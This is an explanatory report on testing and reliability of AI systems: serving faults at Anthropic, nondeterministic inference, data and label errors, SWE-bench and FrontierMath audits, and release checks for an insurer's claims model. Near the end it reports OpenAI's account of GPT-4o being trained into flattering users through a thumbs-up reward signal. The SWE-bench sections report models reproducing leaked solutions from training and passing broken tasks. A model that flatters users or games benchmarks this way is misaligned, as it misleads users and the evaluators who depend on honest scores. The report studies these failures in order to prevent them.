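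In August 2025 Anthropic rewrote this code to remove the mismatch, and took out the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in "approximate top-k", a fast way of finding the most probable tokens. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter, but it returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). In dependability engineering terms, the fault had been dormant until a repair to something else activated it.

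The fault was also very hard to pin down because its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the new code there as a precaution. The company then switched to an exact method, after finding that this no longer slowed the servers as much as it once had.

### Why neither tests nor complaints settled the matter

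Anthropic's usual checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and release to a small group first. The evaluations did not show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that writes a faulty line may see the error message and correct it, so the task counts as a success even though the user waited longer.

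Anthropic also blames its reliance on "noisy evaluations", and some arithmetic shows how much noise can hide. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right, and a test uses 500 fresh questions. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the score, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and half of those answers turn from right to wrong, the test score drops by 0.4 points. Detecting that drop would take about 40,000 questions, enough to make it twice the standard error. In the worst hour, with 16% of requests misrouted, the score would drop by 8 points, which a 500-question test would probably detect. But the test would have to run on the live service during that hour, with its questions routed the same way as everyone else's. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its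 production systems.

Complaints were the other source of evidence, but the first ones, in early August, looked like normal variation in user feedback. By the end of the month, three overlapping faults were causing different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports contradicted one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Its privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Giving engineers free access to everyone's conversations would speed up repairs, but at a serious loss of privacy.

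Anthropic's diagnosis also kept changing. On 9 September its *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates, listed two faults and named Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as the models affected by the second. Three days later Anthropic added Opus 3 to those models. By 17 September Anthropic was reporting three faults, and it now only suspected that the compiler fault had affected Sonnet 4 and could not confirm this.

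Todd Underwood, who led reliability work for machine learning at Google, observed in his conference talk *SRE for ML* (2021) that model quality is so hard to monitor that the public is often first to detect an incident. He added that once models are stable, quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, resource shortages or serving settings. He considered it unresolved whether the people who build a model or the people who run the servers should deal with these problems. The builders understand what the model should do, but in a case like Anthropic's the fault lies in the server team's work.

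### Claude Code in 2026

On 14 April 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported new complaints about Claude's performance. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The servers that run the models were working normally this time, and developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. Willison (2026) pointed out that the problem was in the harness, the software that assembles an agent's instructions and history and runs its tools.

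The first change was deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users had found that it thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's own tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter waits. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. Nothing had malfunctioned, so whether this counts as a failure depends on what users could reasonably expect. It also complicates Anthropic's assurance that it never intentionally degrades its models, because the company knowingly made the same model's answers somewhat worse in exchange for speed. Anthropic announced the change inside the product, though most users kept the new default.

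The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to reduce the computation needed to resume. Instead it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but progressively lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

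This bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

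Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not when it ran on Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and the engineers already knew which change to give it.

The third change was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of internal testing and released the change on 16 April. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 then both scored 3% lower on one evaluation in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Few people would expect an instruction about length to affect the quality of code, which is a good reason to test prompt changes as thoroughly as program changes.

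The causes in 2025 and 2026 were quite different, but in both years three changes reached different users at different times and together looked like one vague decline. Anthropic says specific user reports helped it find the faults in both cases. A customer such as the insurer would therefore do well to record the exact version, settings and time of each bad answer, because a complaint like "it seems worse lately" gives an engineer almost nothing to investigate.

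### Different answers to the same prompt

Faults are harder to investigate because the same prompt can produce different answers, even with the temperature set to zero so that the system always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025), explains why.

Computers store most numbers in these calculations with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

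- (1,230 + 4) + 4: the first step gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and the second step does the same, so the answer is 1,230
- 1,230 + (4 + 4): the first step gives 8, and the second gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240

When a language model generates text, the chip normally adds numbers in a fixed order. Horace He therefore argues against a common explanation for varying answers, that a chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive. When he repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, every result was identical to the last bit.

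The variation comes from other users' requests. A server processes requests in batches, and the fastest way to divide up a sum depends on the size of the batch. A busy server therefore adds the same numbers in a different order from a quiet one, which changes the result slightly. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one the model chooses, and every later token depends on that choice.

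He tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large model whose parameters are public. He asked it 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and 8 gave it as "New York City". When he replaced the relevant operations with versions that always add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

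This kind of consistency slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first consistent version and 42 seconds after some improvement. A slowdown of around 60% is a lot for a busy public service, but an insurer might accept it for the few claims it needs to re-examine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode, built on the same work, for SGLang, a program for running language models.

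Rounding differences can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from their scores. The software that generates the answers often rounds differently from the software that updates the model. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, the scores collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two programs produced identical numbers, and a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

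Many of the differences are harmless in everyday use, since Queens is in New York City and both answers about Feynman were right. They matter more for the insurer's borderline cases. If claims scoring below 0.90 are referred to a person, the same claim would be referred if it scored 0.8999 on a busy morning but not if it scored 0.9001 on a quiet night. A customer who complains about the night-time decision may find that nobody can reproduce it.

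Identical answers are mostly useful for finding faults. If two servers with the same chips and software should agree to the last digit, any disagreement points to a wrong setting or a damaged chip. If small differences are normal, the insurer has to decide how large a difference is worth investigating, and some real faults will cause differences too small to be investigated. Identical answers can also be wrong, because a model that misreads a policy would misread it the same way every time.

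## Reviewing the data

Many of the failures described so far began in the data, where someone could have found the fault before training. At the insurer, anyone reading through the records could have noticed that every burst-pipe claim came with a plumber's invoice. But checking records is slow and brings little credit, so teams tend to put it off.

### How data faults arise and travel

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when AI developers neglect data work. Between May and July 2020, the researchers interviewed 53 people who were building AI systems in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. All of them worked on high-stakes uses, such as cancer detection, lending and landslide detection. The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a series of harmful effects that starts with a data problem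 and compounds over time. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

| Source of the cascade | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the physical world | 54.7% | Weather moved a traffic camera slightly, and the model stopped detecting violations |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | A model predicted poaching sites from records that left out most poaching attacks |
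| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Field workers forgot to reset a GPS app, which recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Poor documentation | 20.8% | Partners changed the format of the data, and a medical robotics team lost four months of recordings |

Cascades that began in the physical world took the longest to appear, sometimes two or three years, and almost always appeared after release. In one case, models trained on spotless images to detect eye disease failed in use when images had small specks of dust on them.

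The percentages are based on what the 53 people interviewed remembered, and many of these people were found through the researchers' professional networks and personal contacts, so the figures don't measure how common data problems are across all AI projects. The interviews are better evidence of how such problems stay hidden. Most teams judged their data by the model's accuracy, which measures how well the model fits the records but not whether the records are right.

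An interviewee who worked on credit and insurance estimated that 10% to 15% of insurers' past decisions on claims were wrong, with no way to correct them. If the lower figure held for the insurer in this report, 2,000 of its 20,000 held-out decisions would be wrong. The insurer's model matches 99% of the held-out decisions, so it disagrees with only 200. It would therefore have repeated at least 1,800 of the mistakes, and the test would have counted them as correct.

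Incentives partly explain why data is neglected. Developers told Sambasivan and colleagues that new models bring publications and jobs, while improvements to data are hard to track or reward. The people who collect the data often gain even less. One health worker in India said her pay stayed the same whether or not she did the work well, and in a few projects field workers made up data.

### Rules for single records

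The easiest check is to compare each record with a schema, a written description of the fields a record must have and the values each field may hold. The insurer's schema might require a claim to have a policy number, a date and an amount between £1 and £500,000. A program can test every record against these rules in seconds.

Rules that compare fields catch more errors than rules that check each field alone. The broker mentioned earlier puts the month first on its forms, so the insurer's software reads an accident date of 03/04 as 3 April instead of 4 March. Both are real dates, so a rule that checks only that field accepts either. A rule that an accident cannot happen after its own claim will reject 3 April if the claim arrived on 10 March, but not if it arrived in May.

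Counting rejections helps here too. Of the 365 dates in a year, the software would reject the 221 with a day above 12, because it would read the day as the month. It would read 12 correctly, such as 5 May, and silently store the wrong date for the other 132. If the software suddenly rejects about 60% of one broker's forms, that is a strong clue, provided somebody sees the count and asks about the forms that got through. The same rules can run on live claims after release.

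A missing value can mean that the answer is unknown, the question doesn't apply, or a program lost the answer. Some programs fill the gap with a zero. If the average repair estimate is £1,000 and a fifth of the estimates are missing, zeros would lower the average to £800, and a model would learn that many serious accidents cost nothing to repair. It is safer to record that the value is missing and to count the gaps separately for each broker, form and month.

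Deleting incomplete records can also do harm. One person Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed described a medication tracker for older adults that stopped receiving data from a user, who turned out to have died. The interviewee worried that in mental health, too, a gap in the data could be a sign that someone was getting worse. A team that deletes records with gaps may therefore lose data on the patients it most needs to learn about.

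### Duplicates and leakage

Duplicates give some cases too much weight in training, and they can also spoil the test. Suppose 10,000 customers sent the same claim by post and online, so that these claims account for 20,000 of the insurer's 100,000 records. The insurer picks 80% of the records at random for training and keeps 20% for testing. The expected number of test records with a copy in the training data is

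20,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3,200, or 16% of the test.

If the model gets 5% of new claims wrong but has memorized the answers to the copies, the measured error rate will be only 0.84 × 5% = 4.2%. The insurer should remove duplicates before it splits the data. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing records, but two versions of a claim may have different reference numbers and slightly different wording, so the search also has to find near matches.

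This is one form of leakage, in which test items, or clues to their answers, get into the training data. If the insurer trains the model itself, it can guard against leakage simply by testing on claims that arrived after the training data ended. It can't do this so easily with a language model it buys, because it doesn't know everything the supplier used for training, but it can at least keep its test claims off the internet.

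### Finding wrong labels

A label is the answer recorded for an example, such as "pay" or "refuse" for a claim. Checking every label by hand is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to pick out the suspicious ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed a method that uses a model's own predictions. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. Train a model on most of the records and have it give a probability for every possible label on the rest. Repeat with different parts left out, until every record has probabilities from a model that did not train on it.
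2. For each label, take the records that carry it and average the probability that the model gave to that label. This average is the label's threshold.
3. For each record, find the labels whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. If there are none, leave the record alone.
4. Flag the record if the label from step 3 differs from the recorded one.

The threshold for label j is tⱼ = (1/nⱼ) × Σ pⱼ(x), where nⱼ is the number of records labelled j, pⱼ(x) is the probability of j for record x, and the sum runs over those nⱼ records.

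Here are five invented claims:

| Claim | Recorded decision | Probability of "pay" | Probability of "refuse" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pay | 0.96 | 0.04 | Keep |
| B | Pay | 0.94 | 0.06 | Keep |
| C | Pay | 0.20 | 0.80 | Flag |
| D | Refuse | 0.55 | 0.45 | Leave alone |
| E | Refuse | 0.25 | 0.75 | Keep |

The thresholds are

- pay: (0.96 + 0.94 + 0.20) ÷ 3 = 0.70
- refuse: (0.45 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.60

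Claim C is recorded as "pay", but the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.80, which is above the threshold of 0.60, so the method flags it. For claim D, the model gives "pay" a probability of 0.55, which disagrees slightly with the record. A rule that flagged every disagreement would flag D, but the method doesn't, because the model usually gives "pay" claims a much higher probability and 0.55 is below the threshold.

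Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer. That assumption can easily fail in an insurer's records. If tired staff make most of their mistakes on long flood claims, the chance of error also depends on the kind of claim. Confident learning is good at finding labels that clash with the pattern in the data, but it misses errors that are part of the pattern. If staff have always refused a certain kind of valid claim, the model will learn to refuse it with high confidence, and the method will flag none of those refusals.

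### The audit of ten test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. They estimated how many labels in each were wrong and flagged that many, starting with those the model scored as least likely compared with an alternative. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked every flagged item in eight of the datasets and a random sample of the flagged items in the two largest. Five workers checked each item, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

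| Test set | Contents | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs in 10 classes | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs in 100 classes | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 6,825,383 | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% |

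The average error rate across all ten sets was at least 3.3%. On average, people confirmed about half of the flagged labels, but only a fifth of those in CIFAR-10. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* also reports a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors that confident learning flags and those that people recognise.

The 2021 paper advises caution about relying on the method's picks alone. The method's precision varies widely between datasets. In AudioSet, a collection of sound clips, reviewers confirmed 275 of the 307 flagged labels.

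Unflagged labels can also be wrong. Experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures, about half of them flagged and half chosen at random from the rest. They judged 41.4% of the flagged labels and 16.0% of the unflagged ones wrong. Since 89% of ImageNet was unflagged, errors in the unflagged labels add about 0.89 × 16% ≈ 14 percentage points to the overall error rate, which brings it closer to 20% than to 6%. Checking a random sample of what a filter has passed is the simplest way to estimate how many faults remain.

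That 20% depends on what counts as an error. The 16.0% error rate among unflagged pictures includes 9.1 points for pictures that fitted both the recorded label and another one, and only 3.2 points for pictures where the experts agreed that a different label was right. Because ImageNet allows one label per picture, much of the error comes from the labelling scheme rather than careless work.

Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it greatly changed the ranking on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large model, came first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce the labellers' habits. This result needs some caution, because each corrected label was an alternative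 that a ResNet-50 had proposed, which may favour related models. The researchers also calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if mislabelled images made up 9% of the test instead of 2.9%, and company records may well contain that many errors.

### Records of origin and permitted use

A reviewer who finds something odd in the data needs to know where the data came from. A record of origin gives the source, the date, the equipment or form, and every later change. Sambasivan and colleagues describe a clean-energy developer who had to guess at missing details of power-plant data, and whose timestamps turned out not to match those of the satellite images. An aquaculture team kept careful field notes, and a record of when someone had stopped for lunch later helped it diagnose a fault and save a large part of a dataset that would have been very hard to collect again.

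The record should also state what the owner of the data may use it for. The insurer's customers sent medical reports so that it could settle their claims, and they may not have agreed to let it train a model on those reports. Data laws impose further duties. If the insurer has tagged each file with its source and permitted uses, it can leave out files it isn't allowed to use and find which models to retrain if a customer withdraws consent.

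### Three reviews of SWE-bench

Test data need the same care as training data, and coding benchmarks show how much a careful review can miss. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, and has to change the code. Hidden tests, taken from the fix the project's developers made, then check whether the change solves the problem without breaking anything else.

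These tests can reject correct solutions because the developers wrote them to check their own fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example in which a solution passes only if it produces a warning with an exact wording. The project's developers had agreed on that wording in a discussion that is not included in what the model is given.

OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. They rated from 0 to 3 how unclear each description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. Three people rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them gave a 2 or 3. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. Its score also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and not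 just hard ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, was later confident that only 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was flawed. It pointed out that three people had checked every task and that the projects' maintainers had accepted every fix. But a maintainer's approval shows only that one fix was good, not that the tests would pass other good fixes.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave the results of a second review. It covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

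- 35.5% had tests that insisted on details the description didn't mention. One test required a function with the name "get_annotation", so a correct solution with any other name failed.
- 18.8% had tests for extra features. One description covered a single problem, but the tests also checked the fixes for two others.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The 138 tasks were ones that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16.4%, were faulty, which is well above Epoch AI's estimate. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

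Some models had prior knowledge of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description left out, and connected it with a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks, which it must have seen in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

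About five months after that recommendation, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers reviewed it separately. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

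| | August 2024 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
| Tasks reviewed in depth | 1,699, chosen at random | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Human reviewers per task | 3 | At least 6 | 5 |
| Main faults sought | Unclear descriptions, tests that reject valid solutions | The same, and leaked solutions | The same test faults, misleading descriptions, tests that accept incomplete work |
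| Result | 68.3% discarded | 59.4% of the 138 faulty | About 30% of 731 broken |

The 2024 reviewers were already looking for tests that reject valid solutions, so it is odd that so many got through. OpenAI does not fully explain why, but the two reviews differed in several ways. The 2024 reviewers did not necessarily know the projects, and they had to imagine which other solutions someone might write. By 2026 a much stronger model had made 64 attempts at each task. The fault is hard to overlook when an engineer can see a sensible solution fail because of a function's name. The later reviewers also had far fewer tasks and could spend more effort on each.

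OpenAI warned in 2024 that models had probably been trained on some of the material. Its reviewers could not detect such leakage by judging the tasks, because reading a task does not show what a model has memorized.

The February audit was likely to miss tests that accept incomplete work. Such tests raise scores, so they mostly affect tasks that models pass, and OpenAI had chosen tasks that o3 often failed. In SWE-bench Pro, engineers named these weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Models also seem to have passed some broken tasks. The best pass rate was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark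 after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The insurer could make the same mistake if it reviewed only the decisions that customers complain about. Customers complain about wrongful refusals but rarely about claims that the insurer should not have paid.

### Faulty answers in other benchmarks

Even problems written by experts can have such faults. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written and checked by specialists. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total was higher after human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Few people can check the answer to a problem that takes a specialist days to solve, which probably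 helps explain why so many errors remained.

The airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, had a similar problem. According to Rabanser and colleagues, Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of the 50 tasks contained errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 for their main results. Agents were more accurate on these tasks, and their confidence also appeared to match their accuracy more closely. If an agent is 90% sure of each of ten answers and gets nine right, but errors in the answer key cause three of the nine to be marked wrong, it scores 60% and appears badly overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, presumably because an error in the key causes the same right answer to be marked wrong every time.

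### Cost and disagreement

The Mechanical Turk workers spent about 5 seconds on each ImageNet picture and the experts spent 67, so having five workers check each of the 5,440 flagged pictures would take about 38 hours of work in total. Having two experts check each of the full 50,000 would take about 1,860 hours. The workers' review was fairly accurate on the flagged pictures, where they found almost the same share of errors as the experts, but it could not find errors among the other 44,560 because it did not cover them. A sensible insurer would therefore spend most of its review budget on flagged claims and keep some for a random sample of the rest.

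Reviewers also disagree. The ImageNet experts initially agreed on only 77% of the pictures and settled the others together. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases.

How a team combines conflicting judgments can matter as much as who makes them. Suppose each reviewer notices a real fault 70% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound task 10% of the time, and suppose they err independently, which is optimistic. With three reviewers, the two obvious rules give these results:

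| Rule | Faulty tasks discarded | Sound tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Discard if anyone objects | 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% |
| Discard if at least two object | 78.4% | 2.8% |

OpenAI used the stricter rule in 2024 and accepted losing some good tasks. That is reasonable for a benchmark with tasks to spare, but it would be a poor way to clean the insurer's training data. The claims people argue about are often the unusual ones, and a model that never sees them in training will handle them badly.

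Some disagreements have no right answer. The interviewee who worked on insurance told Sambasivan and colleagues that two people can differ on whether to accept a claim. If two experienced assessors still disagree after discussing a claim, the insurer can record both opinions and leave the claim out of the accuracy score. Similar claims are also good candidates for referral to a person.

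## Reviewing the model and its code before release

Suppose the insurer's developers want fewer mistakes on flood claims. They collect more past flood claims, change the program that reads flood reports and retrain the model. Before the new version decides real claims, it goes through a series of checks, each suited to finding different faults.

| Check | A fault it could reveal | A fault it would probably miss |
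|---|---|---|
| Code review, in which a colleague reads the change | The program treats inches of water as centimetres | A misleading pattern that the model learned from the data |
| Unit tests on small pieces of code | A blank date crashes the program | Two pieces that each work but use different units |
| Pipeline test, from raw data to a working model | The training step rejects the new file format | Wrong labels, which pass through every step without an error |
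| Regression test on past claims | Claims the old version got right and the new one gets wrong | Trouble with a kind of claim that is not in the test |
| Results by subgroup | Many errors on thefts behind a good average | Errors in a group that nobody thought to separate |
| Reworded inputs | A refusal when the customer writes "nicked" instead of "stolen" | A mistake the model makes in every wording |
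| Independent validation | A poor definition of a correct refusal, which all the builders had accepted | An error in records that the validators also trust |
| Trial on live claims | A server that cannot load the new model | A rare failure, or one that takes months to appear |

In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google compared training a model to compiling a program from two kinds of source, code and data, both of which need testing. Training usually takes too long to repeat after every code edit, but they found that running a single training step on random data catches many common mistakes. A developer can also try training the model to memorise a few examples. If it can't, the learning code is probably broken.

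The insurer's new program might record water depth in centimetres while the training program is written for metres, and each would still pass its own tests. A pipeline test runs the whole chain and checks that the resulting model performs acceptably. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found this test far less common than most others on their list. The teams that had one often left training out of it, partly because their training process was a collection of improvised scripts and manual steps.

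The last check is a canary trial, in which the new version handles a small share of real requests and the team widens its use only if nothing goes wrong. Breck and colleagues found canary trials common at Google and good at catching models that would not run, though usually long after the engineering decision that caused the problem. A smaller organisation may have too few cases to detect much else. The insurer receives about 2,300 claims a week. If the new version decides 5% of them, it handles about 115, of which perhaps 7 are thefts. Even if it gets 10% of thefts wrong, there is a 48% chance (0.9⁷) that it makes no mistake on those 7.

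A silent trial gives more evidence. The new version processes all 2,300 claims while the old one still makes the decisions. About 140 of the claims are for theft, and the new version gets about 14 of those wrong without harming anyone. But because nobody acts on its answers, the insurer doesn't learn how customers and staff would respond to them.

### Better on average, worse on some claims

The insurer runs both versions on the same 1,000 past claims, after staff have rechecked the recorded answers.

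| Kind of claim | Claims | Old version wrong | New version wrong | Repaired | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 40 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Theft | 60 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Everything else | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Overall accuracy rises from 99.0% to 99.2%, but the error rate on theft claims goes from zero to 10%. This can happen because the same numbers inside the model affect every kind of claim, so training that improves its answers on floods can also change those on thefts. A regression test that compares only the totals would pass the new version. The developers find the six newly wrong claims only if they compare the two versions claim by claim.

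The gain is doubtful. Fourteen outcomes changed, eight for the better and six for the worse. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 79% of the time. The evidence about thefts is stronger, since six changes would all be for the worse by chance only 1 time in 64. However, a developer who looks at 30 kinds of claim, each with six changes, has a 38% chance of finding at least one such pattern by luck. The sensible next step is to test several hundred more thefts.

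Randomness in training also changes some individual answers, as Breck and colleagues note. The insurer can measure this by retraining the old version on its old data and counting the claims on which the original and retrained models give different answers. If the answers differ on 12 claims in 1,000, 14 changed outcomes are unremarkable.

Breck and colleagues suggest that release rules set two limits for each subgroup: a fixed limit on errors (such as a rate below 5%) and a limit on how much worse results may get from one version to the next (such as 1%). The insurer's results on thefts would fail both. The fixed limit is needed because small declines add up. If each release may raise the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, ten releases can take it from 1% to 3% without breaking the limit on change between versions. A fixed limit of 2% would stop the sixth release.

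Someone still has to choose which groups to check. One team at Google had no way to notice poor predictions confined to a single country, and realised this only when the interviewers asked. A speech team was confident that its system could not be biased because the system received only "vectors of numbers". When the interviewers asked whether it worked well for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team agreed that it had not considered this.

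A model may also decide a claim correctly only when the customer words it in a familiar way. To test this, the insurer could take 200 claims and write each in five ways without changing the facts. Suppose 960 of the 1,000 answers are right. If the 40 errors fall on 40 different claims, the model gets only 160 of the 200 claims right in every wording. If the errors all fall on 8 claims, it gets 192 right. Accuracy is 96% either way, but in the first case a fifth of customers could lose a valid claim because of how they phrased it. A person who knows the policy should check the rewordings. A programmer may think "my phone was stolen" and "my phone is missing" are equivalent, but they differ under a policy that covers theft and excludes loss.

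### The ML Test Score

Breck and colleagues arranged their advice as a checklist of 28 tests in four groups of seven. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point if the test runs automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals. The insurer might score as follows:

| Group | Two of the seven tests | Insurer's points |
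|---|---|---|
| Data | Inputs match a schema; new code that prepares inputs has tests | 4 |
| Model | A simpler model does no better; quality is good enough in every important group | 3.5 |
| Infrastructure | The whole pipeline has a test; the team can quickly return to the previous version | 3 |
| Monitoring | Training and live systems calculate the same values; the model is not too old | 0.5 |

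The insurer has 11 points in all, but its score is 0.5. Breck and colleagues say systems in that band are "not totally untested" but may have serious holes in their reliability. Taking the minimum stops a team from making up for poor monitoring with more tests of its data. Breck and colleagues gave every test equal weight because teams have different priorities, so two systems with the same score may carry quite different risks.

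No test on the list was used by more than 80% of the teams surveyed. One team discovered a completely untested thousand-line file that created its model's inputs. Comparing training and live calculations would have caught the insurer's mistake with policy lengths. This test is one of the harder ones to build and was among the least used, although mismatches between the two calculations had caused trouble for many teams.

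The checklist mainly concerns models that their owners train continuously on labelled examples. An insurer that rents a language model can't check whether the supplier's training is reproducible, and none of the 28 tests covers changes to a prompt. Some teams at Google found several tests hard to apply when correct answers were expensive to obtain, as they usually are for open-ended conversation.

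### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of how it came to release the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May 2025 with much more detail about training and review.

The last stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

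In a hypothetical example, a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model might give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the candid answer 8 and the flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal scores them 5 and 9.

- With 30% of the weight on thumbs, the candid answer gets 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1 and the flattering one gets 6.9.
- With 40% of the weight on thumbs, the candid answer gets 6.8 and the flattering one gets 7.2.

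A modest change in the weights reverses which answer the training encourages.

OpenAI's checks then gave conflicting results:

| Check | What it showed | Its weakness here |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, on stored prompts | Generally good results, including on behaviour | None of those used for release decisions tracked sycophancy |
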